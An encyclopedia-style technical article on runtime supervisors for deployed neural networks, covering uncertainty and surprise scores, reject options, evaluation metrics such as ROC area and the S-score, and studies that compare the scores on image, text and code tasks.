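# Uncertainty scores as runtime supervisors for deployed neural networks

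## What a runtime supervisor does

A runtime supervisor is software that runs beside a neural network and decides whether the rest of the system may use each of the network's predictions. Supervisors exist because neural networks make mistakes and an ordinary network has no way to decline an input. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit. A last step called softmax turns them into ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the system picks the digit with the largest number. It picks a digit even if the input is a photograph of a shoe. Such a mistake may not matter much in a phone app, but it can in a car. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, describe a self-driving car that crashed into an overturned truck, probably because its training data included too few overturned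 trucks.

Some designers build a reject option into the network. *WisdomNet* (2026) adds one neuron to the output layer, so the network can answer "reject" instead of choosing an ordinary class. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that any change to the rejecting part of such designs means retraining the whole model, which is awkward when most teams start from a network somebody else trained. A separate supervisor leaves the network unchanged. It may examine only the input, as a filter in front of the network, or it may use the network's output and inner activations. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that the filter avoids running the network on inputs it rejects, but that it rejects less well because it has no information about where the network tends to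 go wrong.

The idea is older than deep networks. Researchers in pattern recognition call it the reject option, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule is to answer or reject, whichever has the lower expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and 0.1 for a rejection, because a clerk has to look. If the most likely class has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so rejecting is better whenever p is below 0.9. The rule is optimal if p is the true probability. A network supplies only an estimate of p, often too high, and this causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

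Engineers working on cars began using the word "supervisor" for a component that monitors a neural network. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposed a supervisor that checks during operation whether the input resembles the training data. If it does not, the supervisor switches to a "safe track" written without machine learning, which engineers can certify by conventional means. The paper cites a forerunner from 2007, a newspaper press where a conventional controller took over the ink feed when the neural one predicted badly. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) described the supervisor as a reject option added to a classifier, connecting the work on supervisors with the work on reject options. Weiss and Tonella, who work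 on software testing, define the supervisor's job more broadly as recognising any prediction that the system should not trust, whatever the reason.

### From ranking to deciding

Many of the scores that supervisors use also serve test prioritization, which means ranking unlabelled test inputs so that those likely to expose errors come first. Testers need the right answer for each input to tell whether the network got it wrong, and labelling is expensive. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepGini* that labelling the ImageNet images took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. With a good ranking, testers can stop labelling whenever the money runs out and still have found most of the errors. Researchers grade a ranking by the average percentage of faults detected, which is about 50% for a random order and close to 100% when all the errors come first. On ordinary handwritten digits,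 Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, reached 98% using only one minus the largest softmax value. The same ranking can also be used to choose inputs for retraining, which *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) tested alongside labelling.

A score that ranks test inputs can also be computed in the live system, since the same network yields the same number. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call this use "straightforward" and count prioritization techniques as supervisors. Using the score to make a decision at runtime is harder. A tester ranking a batch only compares its inputs with one another, so the range of the scores doesn't matter. A runtime supervisor must judge a single input before the next camera frame, and it can only compare the score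 with a threshold fixed beforehand. If rain raises every score by the same amount, the order within a rainy batch stays the same, but the share of inputs above the threshold may double.

Weiss and Tonella's 2021 experiments show that a fixed threshold can let through a larger share of errors when the inputs change. They set a threshold for the softmax score to wrongly reject about 1% of ordinary digits. On ordinary test digits, the supervisor accepted 99% of the inputs, and the network misread 3% of those. On digits with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, the supervisor accepted 82% at the same threshold, and the network misread 16% of those.

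Some runtime designs still rank predictions by uncertainty. *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (2026) describes a checker for automated decisions about light paths in a fibre network. It sends the most uncertain q% of predictions to a closer check, which ends in "accept" or "defer". This requires a batch, or at least a record of recent predictions, and it flags the same share of predictions whether the model is doing well or failing.

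### One input from score to fallback

A runtime supervisor compares the uncertainty score u(x) of an input x with a threshold t. It accepts the network's prediction if u(x) < t and rejects it if u(x) ≥ t. Weiss and Tonella ask that u increase strictly with the chance that the prediction is wrong or, where the network outputs a quantity such as a steering angle, with the size of the error. Real scores only approximate this. Machine-learning papers such as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) call the same accept-or-reject rule selective classification.

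Suppose a machine reads digits from paper forms, and one handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 4. The network's softmax values are 0.55 for the 1, 0.41 for the 4 and 0.04 for all other digits combined. The supervisor subtracts the largest value from one to get an uncertainty score of 0.45. This is above its threshold of 0.30, so it rejects the prediction, and the fallback is to show the image to a clerk. The next digit is a clear 7 with a softmax value of 0.98. Its score is only 0.02, so the machine enters the 7 without human review.

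*Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2025) simulates this arrangement for diabetic retinopathy, passing a case to a human expert when the network's largest softmax value falls below a threshold such as 0.7. In a moving car there is no time to consult an expert, and Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, suggest that the car turn on its warning lights and slowly come to a stop.

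### Four outcomes and the rates they give

A prediction is right or wrong, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are from an invented example in which the form-reading machine has handled 1,000 digits and the network read 950 of them correctly.

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false alarms, or false positives) | 135 |
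| Accepted | 10 (misses, or false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Here, "positive" means flagged, not good, so a true positive is a wrong prediction that the supervisor rejected.

The detection rate is the share of wrong predictions that the supervisor flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right predictions that it flags, 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so the network had correctly read about seven in ten of the rejected digits that the clerk checks. The acceptance rate is the share of all predictions that the supervisor does not flag, 865 out of 1,000, or 86.5%. Rejecting the 135 flagged digits raises the network's accuracy from 95% on all digits to 98.8% on the accepted ones.

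Precision depends heavily on how often the network errs. If a better network gets only 10 digits in 1,000 wrong, and the supervisor keeps its detection rate of 80% and its false-alarm rate of 10%, it catches 8 errors and raises 99 false alarms. Precision drops to about 7% because there are fewer errors to catch, even though the supervisor separates right from wrong predictions as well as before.

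These figures are all for one threshold. If the operator lowers it, the supervisor catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, from rejecting nothing (0% and 0%) to rejecting everything (100% and 100%). The table gives one point on the curve, 80% detection at 10% false alarms. If straight lines join that point to the two ends, the area underneath is 0.85. The area under a ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a score unrelated to errors and 1 for a score that perfectly separates wrong predictions from right ones.

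The area under the ROC curve is a popular way to compare scores because it needs no threshold, but supervisors with similar areas can differ greatly at a particular false-alarm rate. Henriksson and colleagues tested two supervisors on the same image classifier, mixing in images from a foreign collection and counting those images, rather than wrong predictions, as positives. The ROC areas were 0.87 and 0.86, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, one supervisor detected 42% of the foreign images and the other detected none. Weiss and Tonella prefer average precision, which averages precision over the possible thresholds, because they argue that errors are usually rare and the ROC area doesn't account for that.

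### Missing knowledge and ambiguous inputs

Even a human reader can't tell whether the ambiguous stroke is a 1 or a 4. The image doesn't contain the information needed to decide, so more training wouldn't help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the thing being predicted. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has failed to learn. For example, a network that has seen only Arabic digits will misread the Roman numeral IV, which any educated reader would recognize as four. A network trained only on images with clean backgrounds may also misread a clear 4 on a speckled one.

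A high score alone does not show which of the two caused it. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella expected to find ambiguous digits among the 300 with the most evenly spread softmax values in a standard test set of 10,000, but they found only 18 that looked even possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were not valid digits, and some were ordinary digits that the network had failed to classify with confidence.

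The remedy depends on the cause of the uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, the developer can collect more training data. For aleatoric uncertainty, Weiss and Tonella write that the only practical remedy is an input with more information, such as a second image or an answer from the person who filled in the form. The boundary between the two depends on the set-up, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that neither notion is absolute. For example, a stroke that is ambiguous alone may be clear to a system that also sees the digits around it, but that system also has more to learn.

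The usual shorthand is that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this does not fit the standard way of measuring it. The measure splits the total uncertainty about a label Y, given the training data D, into two terms (each averaged over possible data sets):

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

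J stands for the unknown fact that governs the labels. The first term, the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew J, counts as aleatoric. The second, the information that J and Y share, counts as epistemic. Young then imagines a world with two places. Every label at place 0 is a coin flip, while every label at place 1 equals J, which is itself either 0 or 1 with equal chance. All the training data come from place 0, and the network has to predict a label at place 1. Someone who knew J would have no doubt about that label, so the first term is zero and the whole uncertainty, one bit, is epistemic. A million more examples from place 0 would not reduce it, because they carry no information about J, but a single example from place 1 would remove it.

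More data helps only if it includes the kinds of input the network has yet to learn. Another million Arabic digits will not teach a network to read Roman numerals. For a noisy version of this example, Young shows that if Roman numerals make up a small share of the training data, the data set must grow roughly in inverse proportion to that share before they help much. Besides blocking predictions, a supervisor can help identify what data to collect, since the unfamiliar inputs it rejects are of the kinds the training data missed.

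### How a supervisor differs from a rule-based monitor

Engineers used safety monitors on machines long before neural networks. Unlike an uncertainty score, a classical monitor applies a rule about the hazard itself. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not collide with a human. The engineer turns this requirement into a rule about quantities the robot can measure: the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser, must stay greater than the braking distance at the current speed. When it does not, the robot brakes. An inspector can check this rule on paper.

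This approach doesn't work for tasks that depend on camera images. An emergency braking system should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it for a moving vehicle. A laser detects an obstacle in both cases, and a car that stopped for every obstacle would be of little use. The camera image contains the information needed to tell the two apart, but nobody can write a rule that identifies a pedestrian from raw pixel values. The car uses a neural network for this reason, so the supervisor has to monitor the network itself.

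The supervisor's score therefore measures the network's uncertainty, not the danger on the road. It may be high because the network misread a billboard that has no bearing on where the car goes, or low when the network is confidently wrong about a child. The distance rule avoids both problems because it does not depend on how the network interprets the obstacle, but it cannot tell a child from a parked van. Ferreira and colleagues call traditional monitors indispensable even in systems built around machine learning, where these monitors still check the other sensors.

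## How uncertainty and surprise scores are computed and compared

The form-reading machine in the last section used the simplest uncertainty score, one minus the largest softmax value. Other scores use the rest of the softmax output, repeat the prediction with slightly different networks, or compare the network's inner activations with those it produced on the training data. Some take hundreds of times longer to compute than the simplest score but are often no better at finding errors.

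### Scores from one softmax output

Four common scores need only the softmax values p of a single prediction. In the table, p₍₁₎ is the largest value and p₍₂₎ the second largest. The last two columns give the scores for two outputs, A and B, of an invented three-class network. A higher score always means more uncertainty.

| Score | Formula | Output A (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Output B (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
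| Highest softmax value | 1 − p₍₁₎ | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 1 − (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| DeepGini | 1 − Σ p² | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The highest-softmax score depends only on the winning class's probability. The margin score depends on the gap between the top two classes, and when that gap is small, a slight change to the input could change the prediction. Entropy and DeepGini use all the classes and rise as the probability spreads out. DeepGini is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax distribution differ.

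Entropy and DeepGini are higher for A, because A gives some probability to a third class. The highest-softmax and margin scores are higher for B, where the top two classes tie. If the softmax values were true probabilities, the network would be wrong 40% of the time on outputs like A and 50% of the time on outputs like B, so a supervisor that could reject only one should reject B. Entropy and DeepGini give the opposite order because they measure how unpredictable the label is, which is not quite the same as how likely the top answer is to be wrong.

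Real softmax values are not true probabilities, and outputs like A and B are rare enough that the four scores perform almost identically in experiments. With two classes, the scores always rank inputs identically, because each rises whenever p₍₁₎ falls. Weiss and Tonella got the same average percentage of faults detected, 73.52%, from all four scores on a network that labeled film reviews positive or negative.

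### Scores from repeated predictions

A second family of scores makes several predictions for the same input and measures how much they vary. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is one way to get these predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero on each pass, so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run each input T times, which gives T slightly different outputs y₁, …, y_T.

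For a network that outputs a quantity, the prediction is the mean ȳ of these outputs and the uncertainty score is their variance:

variance = (1/T) Σ (y_t − ȳ)²

If three passes give steering angles of 2, 3 and 4 degrees, the prediction is 3 degrees and the variance is about 0.7. If they give −7, 3 and 13 degrees, the prediction is still 3 degrees, but the variance is about 67. The original method also adds a constant that depends on the model, but Weiss and Tonella point out that a supervisor can ignore it because it shifts every score equally.

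A deep ensemble gets its variation from several copies of the same network, which the developer trains from different random starting weights. Every input runs through all of them. The copies tend to agree on inputs like those in the training data, because they all learned from that data, and to differ on other inputs. When the network predicts a quantity such as a steering angle, each copy can also output its own estimate of the variance, and the score is then the average of those estimates.

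With classes instead of quantities, there are four usual ways to turn the repeated outputs into a score:

- Mean softmax averages the softmax outputs and subtracts the winning class's average from one.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged output.
- The variation ratio is the share of predictions whose top class differs from the overall choice.
- Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the separate outputs.

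Suppose a network reads two images 20 times each with dropout on. One is the ambiguous stroke from the last section, and every pass gives 0.55 for a 1 and 0.45 for a 4. The other is an unfamiliar image, for which 11 passes give a 1 with certainty and 9 give a 4 with certainty. The averaged output is (0.55, 0.45) for both images, so both get a mean-softmax score of 0.45 and a predictive entropy of 0.69. The variation ratio and mutual information are both 0 for the stroke, because the passes agree, but they are 0.45 and 0.69 for the unfamiliar image.

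Mutual information estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which makes it useful for finding inputs to add to the training data. A supervisor must also catch ambiguous inputs, because misreading an ambiguous stroke does as much damage as misreading an unfamiliar image. In this example, a supervisor using mutual information or the variation ratio would accept the stroke.

### Scores from the training data

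Surprise scores use the network's internal activations rather than its output. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced two of them for judging test sets in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They argued that a good test set should include inputs that differ from the training data, but not so much that they are irrelevant, as a traffic sign would be to a network that classifies animals.

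To compute either score, the developer first runs every training input through the trained network and stores the activations of some chosen neurons, usually one layer, as a list of numbers called an activation trace. The score measures how far a new input's trace lies from the stored ones. For a classifier, the comparison is usually with training inputs of the predicted class, because an image may be unusual for a 4 without being unusual for a digit.

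Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the stored traces fill the region around the new one. Write α(x) for the trace of the new input, α(x_i) for the stored traces and n for their number:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(α(x) − α(x_i)), and LSA(x) = −log f(x)

K is a Gaussian function, a smooth bump centred on each stored trace. The density f(x) is the average height of all the bumps at the new trace, so it is high in crowded regions and nearly zero in empty ones. The minus sign makes the score rise as the density falls.

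Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances. If the network predicts a 1, the first is the distance from the input's trace to the closest stored trace for a 1, called the reference point. The second is the distance from the reference point to the closest stored trace of any other class. Dividing the first by the second measures the input's distance relative to how far apart the classes are in that region.

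Suppose a network has one neuron and two stored traces, one for the digit 1 at position 0 and one for the digit 4 at position 10. If an input lands at 2 and the network classifies it as a 1, its DSA is 2/10 = 0.2. An input at −30 that is also classified as a 1 has a DSA of 30/10 = 3.

Some later papers define DSA differently. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) measures the distance to the other class from the new input instead of from the reference point. The input at −30 then scores 30/40 = 0.75, and an input at −3,000 scores just under 1, compared with 300 under the 2018 formula. The newer formula is more sensitive to inputs between two classes, but its score barely rises for inputs far from all the training data, which a surprise score should flag. Thresholds and results for one version of DSA therefore do not carry over to the other.

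A third score, based on the Mahalanobis distance, summarises the training traces by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ instead of storing them all. For a new trace z, the score is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), a squared distance from the mean that gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training traces vary widely.

Results can depend heavily on which layer the developer picks. Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise could identify adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. For one attack on a digit classifier, LSA had a ROC area of 99% when computed from the first layer and 38% when computed from the last hidden layer. An area below 50% means the attacked images tended to have lower surprise than ordinary ones. On small colour photographs, a deep layer worked best for DSA against three of five attacks. In a live system,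 the developer must choose the layer before knowing what kind of unusual input will arrive.

Surprise scores can also miss ambiguous inputs, and more training data would not fix this. An ambiguous digit can produce familiar activations because the training data probably contained similar strokes, some labelled 1 and others 4. Weiss and Tonella therefore write that detectors based on activation patterns cannot help with aleatoric uncertainty. The same is true of autoencoders, separate networks that learn to reproduce the training images and reproduce unfamiliar ones badly.

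### What each score needs and costs

| Score | Access needed | Extra work for each input | Works for quantities such as steering angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax, margin, entropy, DeepGini | Softmax values | Almost none | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout layers that can stay on | One full prediction per pass | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | Several separately trained networks | One full prediction per network | Yes |
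| LSA | Inner activations and training data | Comparison with the stored traces | Yes |
| DSA | Inner activations and training data | Comparison with the stored traces | No |
| Mahalanobis surprise | Inner activations, with a mean and covariance from the training data | One distance calculation | Yes |

A team that buys its network from a supplier may see only the softmax values or only the final label. If it sees only the label, it cannot compute even the simplest score. A team that downloads a pretrained network can usually read its activations but may not have the training data. Weiss and Tonella faced a similar limit in 2021. They used pretrained networks for ImageNet, so they could test dropout on it but not ensembles.

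Weiss and Tonella (2022) timed the scores on a digit test set. The softmax scores took about 1 second, nearly all of it for the network's own predictions. Monte Carlo dropout with 200 passes took 221 seconds, Mahalanobis surprise 60 seconds, LSA 152 seconds and DSA 1,060 seconds. DSA is slow because it compares each new trace with tens of thousands of stored ones. With 60,000 training images and 1,600 neurons, the stored traces hold 96 million numbers, or about 384 megabytes. Processing many inputs in parallel could need 98 gigabytes of memory.

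Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, used better software to cut the computing time by up to 97% without changing the results. The 2018 formula for DSA also allows some of the computation to be done before runtime. The distance from a reference point to the nearest other class does not depend on the new input, so the developer can compute it in advance for every training input. At runtime, the supervisor then has to search only the traces of the predicted class.

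The extra computing time also matters less when the network itself is slow. Asgari and colleagues worked with 17 language models that classify program code, some with several billion parameters. Running the models and extracting their activations took a median of 142 seconds per 1,000 inputs. Computing the surprise scores added about 3 seconds, and computing the softmax scores added less than a hundredth of a second. For models of this size, making 20 dropout passes would take far longer than computing surprise scores.

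### Why a good ranking may supervise badly

Retraining a network can shift its scores relative to a fixed threshold without changing their order, as in the rain example in the last section. Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its supervisor rejects scores of 0.30 or more. A review with the output (0.65, 0.35) has a highest-softmax score of 0.35, so the supervisor rejects it. The developer then trains the network for longer, which makes it more confident and doubles the log-odds of every prediction. The same review now has the output (0.78, 0.22) and a score of 0.22, so the supervisor accepts it. The ranking of the reviews is unchanged, so a test-prioritization study would show no difference between the two networks.

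Surprise scores have no common scale. Kim and colleagues divided the range of LSA into equal intervals, using an upper limit of 2,000 for their digit network, 100 for a network that classified small photographs, and 5 for one of their two steering networks. A developer therefore cannot reuse one network's threshold on another, or assume that it still holds after retraining.

A good ranking can also include a few errors with very low scores. If 10,000 test inputs include 100 errors, and 95 of those errors rank first while the other 5 rank last, the average percentage of faults detected is about 95%, an excellent result. Yet a supervisor would have to reject every input to stop those last 5 errors, because they have the lowest scores.

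Such errors arise partly because softmax confidence depends on which side of a class boundary an input falls and how far it is from that boundary. In a two-class network, the softmax value of the winning class depends only on the difference between the two softmax inputs. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98, and 8 gives 0.9997. A photograph of a shoe may produce activations that are far from every training example but also far from the boundary, on the side of the 1s. The network then classifies the shoe as a 1 with almost complete confidence.

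### Judging the network and supervisor together

It makes little sense to hold a rejected prediction against the network, because the system never uses it. Weiss and Tonella therefore proposed supervised accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the inputs that the supervisor accepts. A supervisor can push it up by rejecting nearly everything, so they always report it alongside the acceptance rate. They also combine the two in the S-score, the harmonic mean of supervised accuracy A and acceptance rate Δ:

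S = 2AΔ / (A + Δ)

In their 2021 study, they used these measures to compare supervisors on four image tasks: handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, European traffic signs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They tested single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and, except on ImageNet, ensembles, with three or four scores for each. For every combination, they set thresholds that would reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of the correct predictions on ordinary validation images. They then ran the supervisors with the same thresholds on ordinary and corrupted test images. The table gives the results for the highest-softmax score at the 10% target, with the ImageNet figures averaged over eight networks.

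| Task | Test images | Accuracy without supervisor | Supervised accuracy | Acceptance rate | S-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.99 | 88% | 0.93 |
| Digits | Corrupted | 0.74 | 0.96 | 48% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 0.82 | 0.89 | 81% | 0.85 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.97 | 75% | 0.85 |
| Traffic signs | Corrupted | 0.79 | 0.97 | 70% | 0.81 |
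| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.84 | 79% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | Corrupted | 0.50 | 0.75 | 54% | 0.63 |

Supervised accuracy was higher than plain accuracy in every row, but the benefit varied a lot. At the same false-alarm target, the supervisor caught nearly nine in ten wrong predictions on ordinary traffic signs but only about half on ordinary ImageNet images. The corrupted CIFAR-10 images are a weak test of changed conditions, because Weiss and Tonella's colour changes hardly affected the network's accuracy.

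In the ImageNet rows, the supervisor accepted 790 out of 1,000 ordinary images, and the network was wrong on about 126 of those. Out of 1,000 corrupted images, the supervisor accepted 540, with about 135 wrong. Almost the same number of errors got through, even though the network made nearly twice as many on the corrupted images, because the supervisor's detection rate rose from about 51% to 73%. But the supervisor also rejected more correct predictions, as the false-alarm rate rose from about 10% to 19%. The share of errors among accepted predictions still rose from 16% to 25%.

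The S-score can be misleading when errors are dangerous. A system with no supervisor accepts everything, so on ordinary ImageNet images it has an accuracy of 0.74, an acceptance rate of 1 and an S-score of 0.85. This beats the supervised system's 0.81. Even on corrupted images, accepting everything gives 0.67 against 0.63. The reason is that the score treats a lost point of acceptance as being about as bad as a lost point of accuracy, which might suit a photo-sorting app but not a car. Weiss and Tonella also give a weighted version:

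S_β = (1 + β²)AΔ / (β²A + Δ)

Values of β below 1 put more weight on accuracy. With β = 0.5, the supervised system scores higher on both ordinary images (0.83 to 0.78) and corrupted ones (0.70 to 0.56).

Weiss and Tonella found that no score was best on every task. Ensembles had the best average rank on the three tasks for which they trained the networks themselves. Part of that advantage comes from better predictions rather than better supervision. On CIFAR-10, the ensembles were right 86% of the time before any rejections, compared with 82% for a single network. Plain softmax scores ranked ahead of most of the dropout variants on the same three tasks and about level with the better variants on ImageNet. These ranks use the equally weighted S-score, so they may not hold for a system in which accuracy matters more.

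Ensembles and dropout needed only about 20 predictions per input to get close to their best supervised accuracy. The variation ratio was the exception because with 20 predictions it can take only a few values, such as 0, 0.05 and 0.10, so a developer may not find a threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate.

### Simple scores against complex ones

In a larger follow-up study in 2022, Weiss and Tonella compared DeepGini with 38 other methods for test prioritization on three image tasks and the film reviews. They repeated the experiments with 100 separately trained networks to reduce the effect of chance. The highest-softmax score, margin and entropy all did about as well as DeepGini. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, for example, DeepGini reached an average percentage of faults detected of 70.9% and the highest-softmax score reached 70.8%. DSA reached 61.2%, and LSA reached 49.8%, which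 is no better than a random order.

The methods that need more computation performed better in some cases. On corrupted digits, Monte Carlo dropout reached 90.6% against 88.1% for the highest-softmax score, but it needed 200 passes per image. DSA and Mahalanobis surprise were clearly better than DeepGini at choosing corrupted film reviews for retraining. This is consistent with surprise measuring how much an input differs from those the network has already seen, since retraining benefits most from unfamiliar inputs.

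Weiss and Tonella used corrupted inputs because they thought adversarial examples had given DeepGini an unfair advantage in the study that introduced it. Many attacks change an image just enough to make the network predict the wrong class, so the right class keeps a fairly high softmax value and the error is easy to detect from the output. DeepGini scored above 98% on adversarial digits in the earlier study but 87.8% on the corrupted ones.

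Three studies from 2026 tested the simple scores against newer methods and on newer networks. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their method with 22 others on four image tasks and two text tasks, each with ordinary, corrupted and adversarial inputs. The four softmax scores had average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7. Recent methods built for prioritization had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7, and some took over an hour.

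Surprise scores did badly in this comparison, with many results near 50%, probably in large part because of how Li and colleagues used them. They sorted the surprise values into intervals and chose inputs to cover as many intervals as possible, instead of putting the most surprising inputs first. A supervisor would use the raw value. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results for DSA in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*. They measured ranking quality as a share of what a perfect ranking would achieve, and DSA came within 0.03 of DeepGini on all 14 of their networks. DSA did less well in Weiss and Tonella's study, possibly because the networks or layers were different.

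Liu and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout ranked errors less well than a random order did on two networks for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Weiss and Tonella had found dropout roughly competitive with softmax, so the poor result may reflect how dropout worked in those two networks more than the method in general.

Asgari and colleagues tried seven scores on the 17 code models, which detect duplicated code, security flaws or signs of poor maintenance. They combined each score with several sampling methods and counted the failures among 200 inspected inputs. Overall, the margin and highest-softmax scores found failures most reliably. For security flaws, random inspection found about 77 failures and the best combinations with softmax scores found about 95. For poor maintenance, though, the best combination used DSA and found about 126 failures, compared with at most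 102 for the highest-softmax score and about 80 for random inspection. Developers would therefore have to test the scores on their own task before relying on one.

Nearly all of these studies concern classification. Asgari and colleagues left out models that write code because their output is a sequence, and scores for a single label do not apply directly to a whole sequence.

### Confidently wrong inputs

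The methods in the 2026 papers are also meant to detect errors that softmax scores miss. Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where two classes are both plausible for an input, from atypicality, where the input is unlike the training examples of the predicted class. Softmax scores mainly capture ambiguity. The shoe that the network reads as a 1 is atypical but not ambiguous, because no other digit scores nearly as high.

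DuFP measures ambiguity and atypicality from the stored activations of the training data. For each class, it finds the distance from the new input to the kth-nearest training example of that class, where k is fixed. A short distance means that the class is dense around the input. The ambiguity score compares the density of the strongest competing class with that of the predicted class, taking into account how common each class is in the training data. The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds them with default weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

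DuFP gave the best ranking in 14 of the 18 settings. Its gain over DeepGini on ordinary inputs was often small: from 77.2% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.9% to 87.4% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The gain was larger on images of clothing, from 83.7% to 87.5%. On the ImageNet task, Li and colleagues had to cut the weight of atypicality to 0.01, which suggests that it helps less when there are many classes with few examples each.

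Adversarial inputs made the largest difference. On a set of house-number photographs, half of them attacked, DeepGini reached 50.3%, which is no better than chance, and DuFP reached 65.8%. If the network misclassifies a share e of the inputs, even a perfect ranking can reach only 1 − e/2, or about 75% when half the inputs are misclassified. DeepGini did well in the study that introduced it. It probably failed here because some of the attacks kept altering the image after the prediction had changed, until the network was confident in the wrong answer.

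Liu and colleagues use a network's training history to try to find inputs that it gets confidently wrong. Developers usually save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Liu and colleagues choose 30 checkpoints and measure the distance between each one's softmax output and the final network's as half the sum of the absolute differences. If the final network's output for an input is (0.98, 0.02) and an earlier checkpoint's was (0.40, 0.60), the distance is half of 0.58 + 0.58, or 0.58. That is large for an input with a highest-softmax score of only 0.02. They average this distance over the checkpoints, standardise it across the test set, and add the final network's standardised margin score.

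The combined score ranked errors better than DeepGini on 13 of the 14 networks. Ranking quality rose only from 0.942 to 0.952 on one CIFAR-10 network, but from 0.725 to 0.844 on film reviews with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. These figures cover all errors, so they do not show how many confident errors moved up the ranking.

Both methods would need changes before they could run as supervisors. They rescale their scores using the whole test set, but a supervisor judges one input at a time, so a developer would have to fix the scaling values beforehand on validation data. Liu and colleagues' method would also have to run about 30 saved networks on every input. This takes roughly as much computation at runtime as a large ensemble, though it avoids the computation needed to train one.

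## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs and harmful failures

Softmax scores respond mainly to ambiguous inputs and surprise scores to unfamiliar ones, but the people who run the system may instead want to know whether the answer is wrong or whether anyone will get hurt. A supervisor that detects one of these well may detect another badly, so a developer has to decide what the supervisor should detect before judging how well it works.

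### Four things a supervisor might detect

Suppose an aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway as it lands. The table gives an invented example of each thing that could go wrong.

| What to detect | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the operating conditions | The aircraft banks at 15 degrees, but the designers allowed for only 10 | The specification |
| Out-of-distribution input | Haze makes the image paler than any training image | The training data |
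| Wrong output | The network marks a road as the runway | The network |
| Harmful error | The aircraft descends towards the road | The whole system |

A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, are those in which its designers intend it to work. They need not match the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 training images for a runway detector against a specification of these conditions, and only 64% met it. A network trained on all the images would be familiar with many views that the specification rules out.

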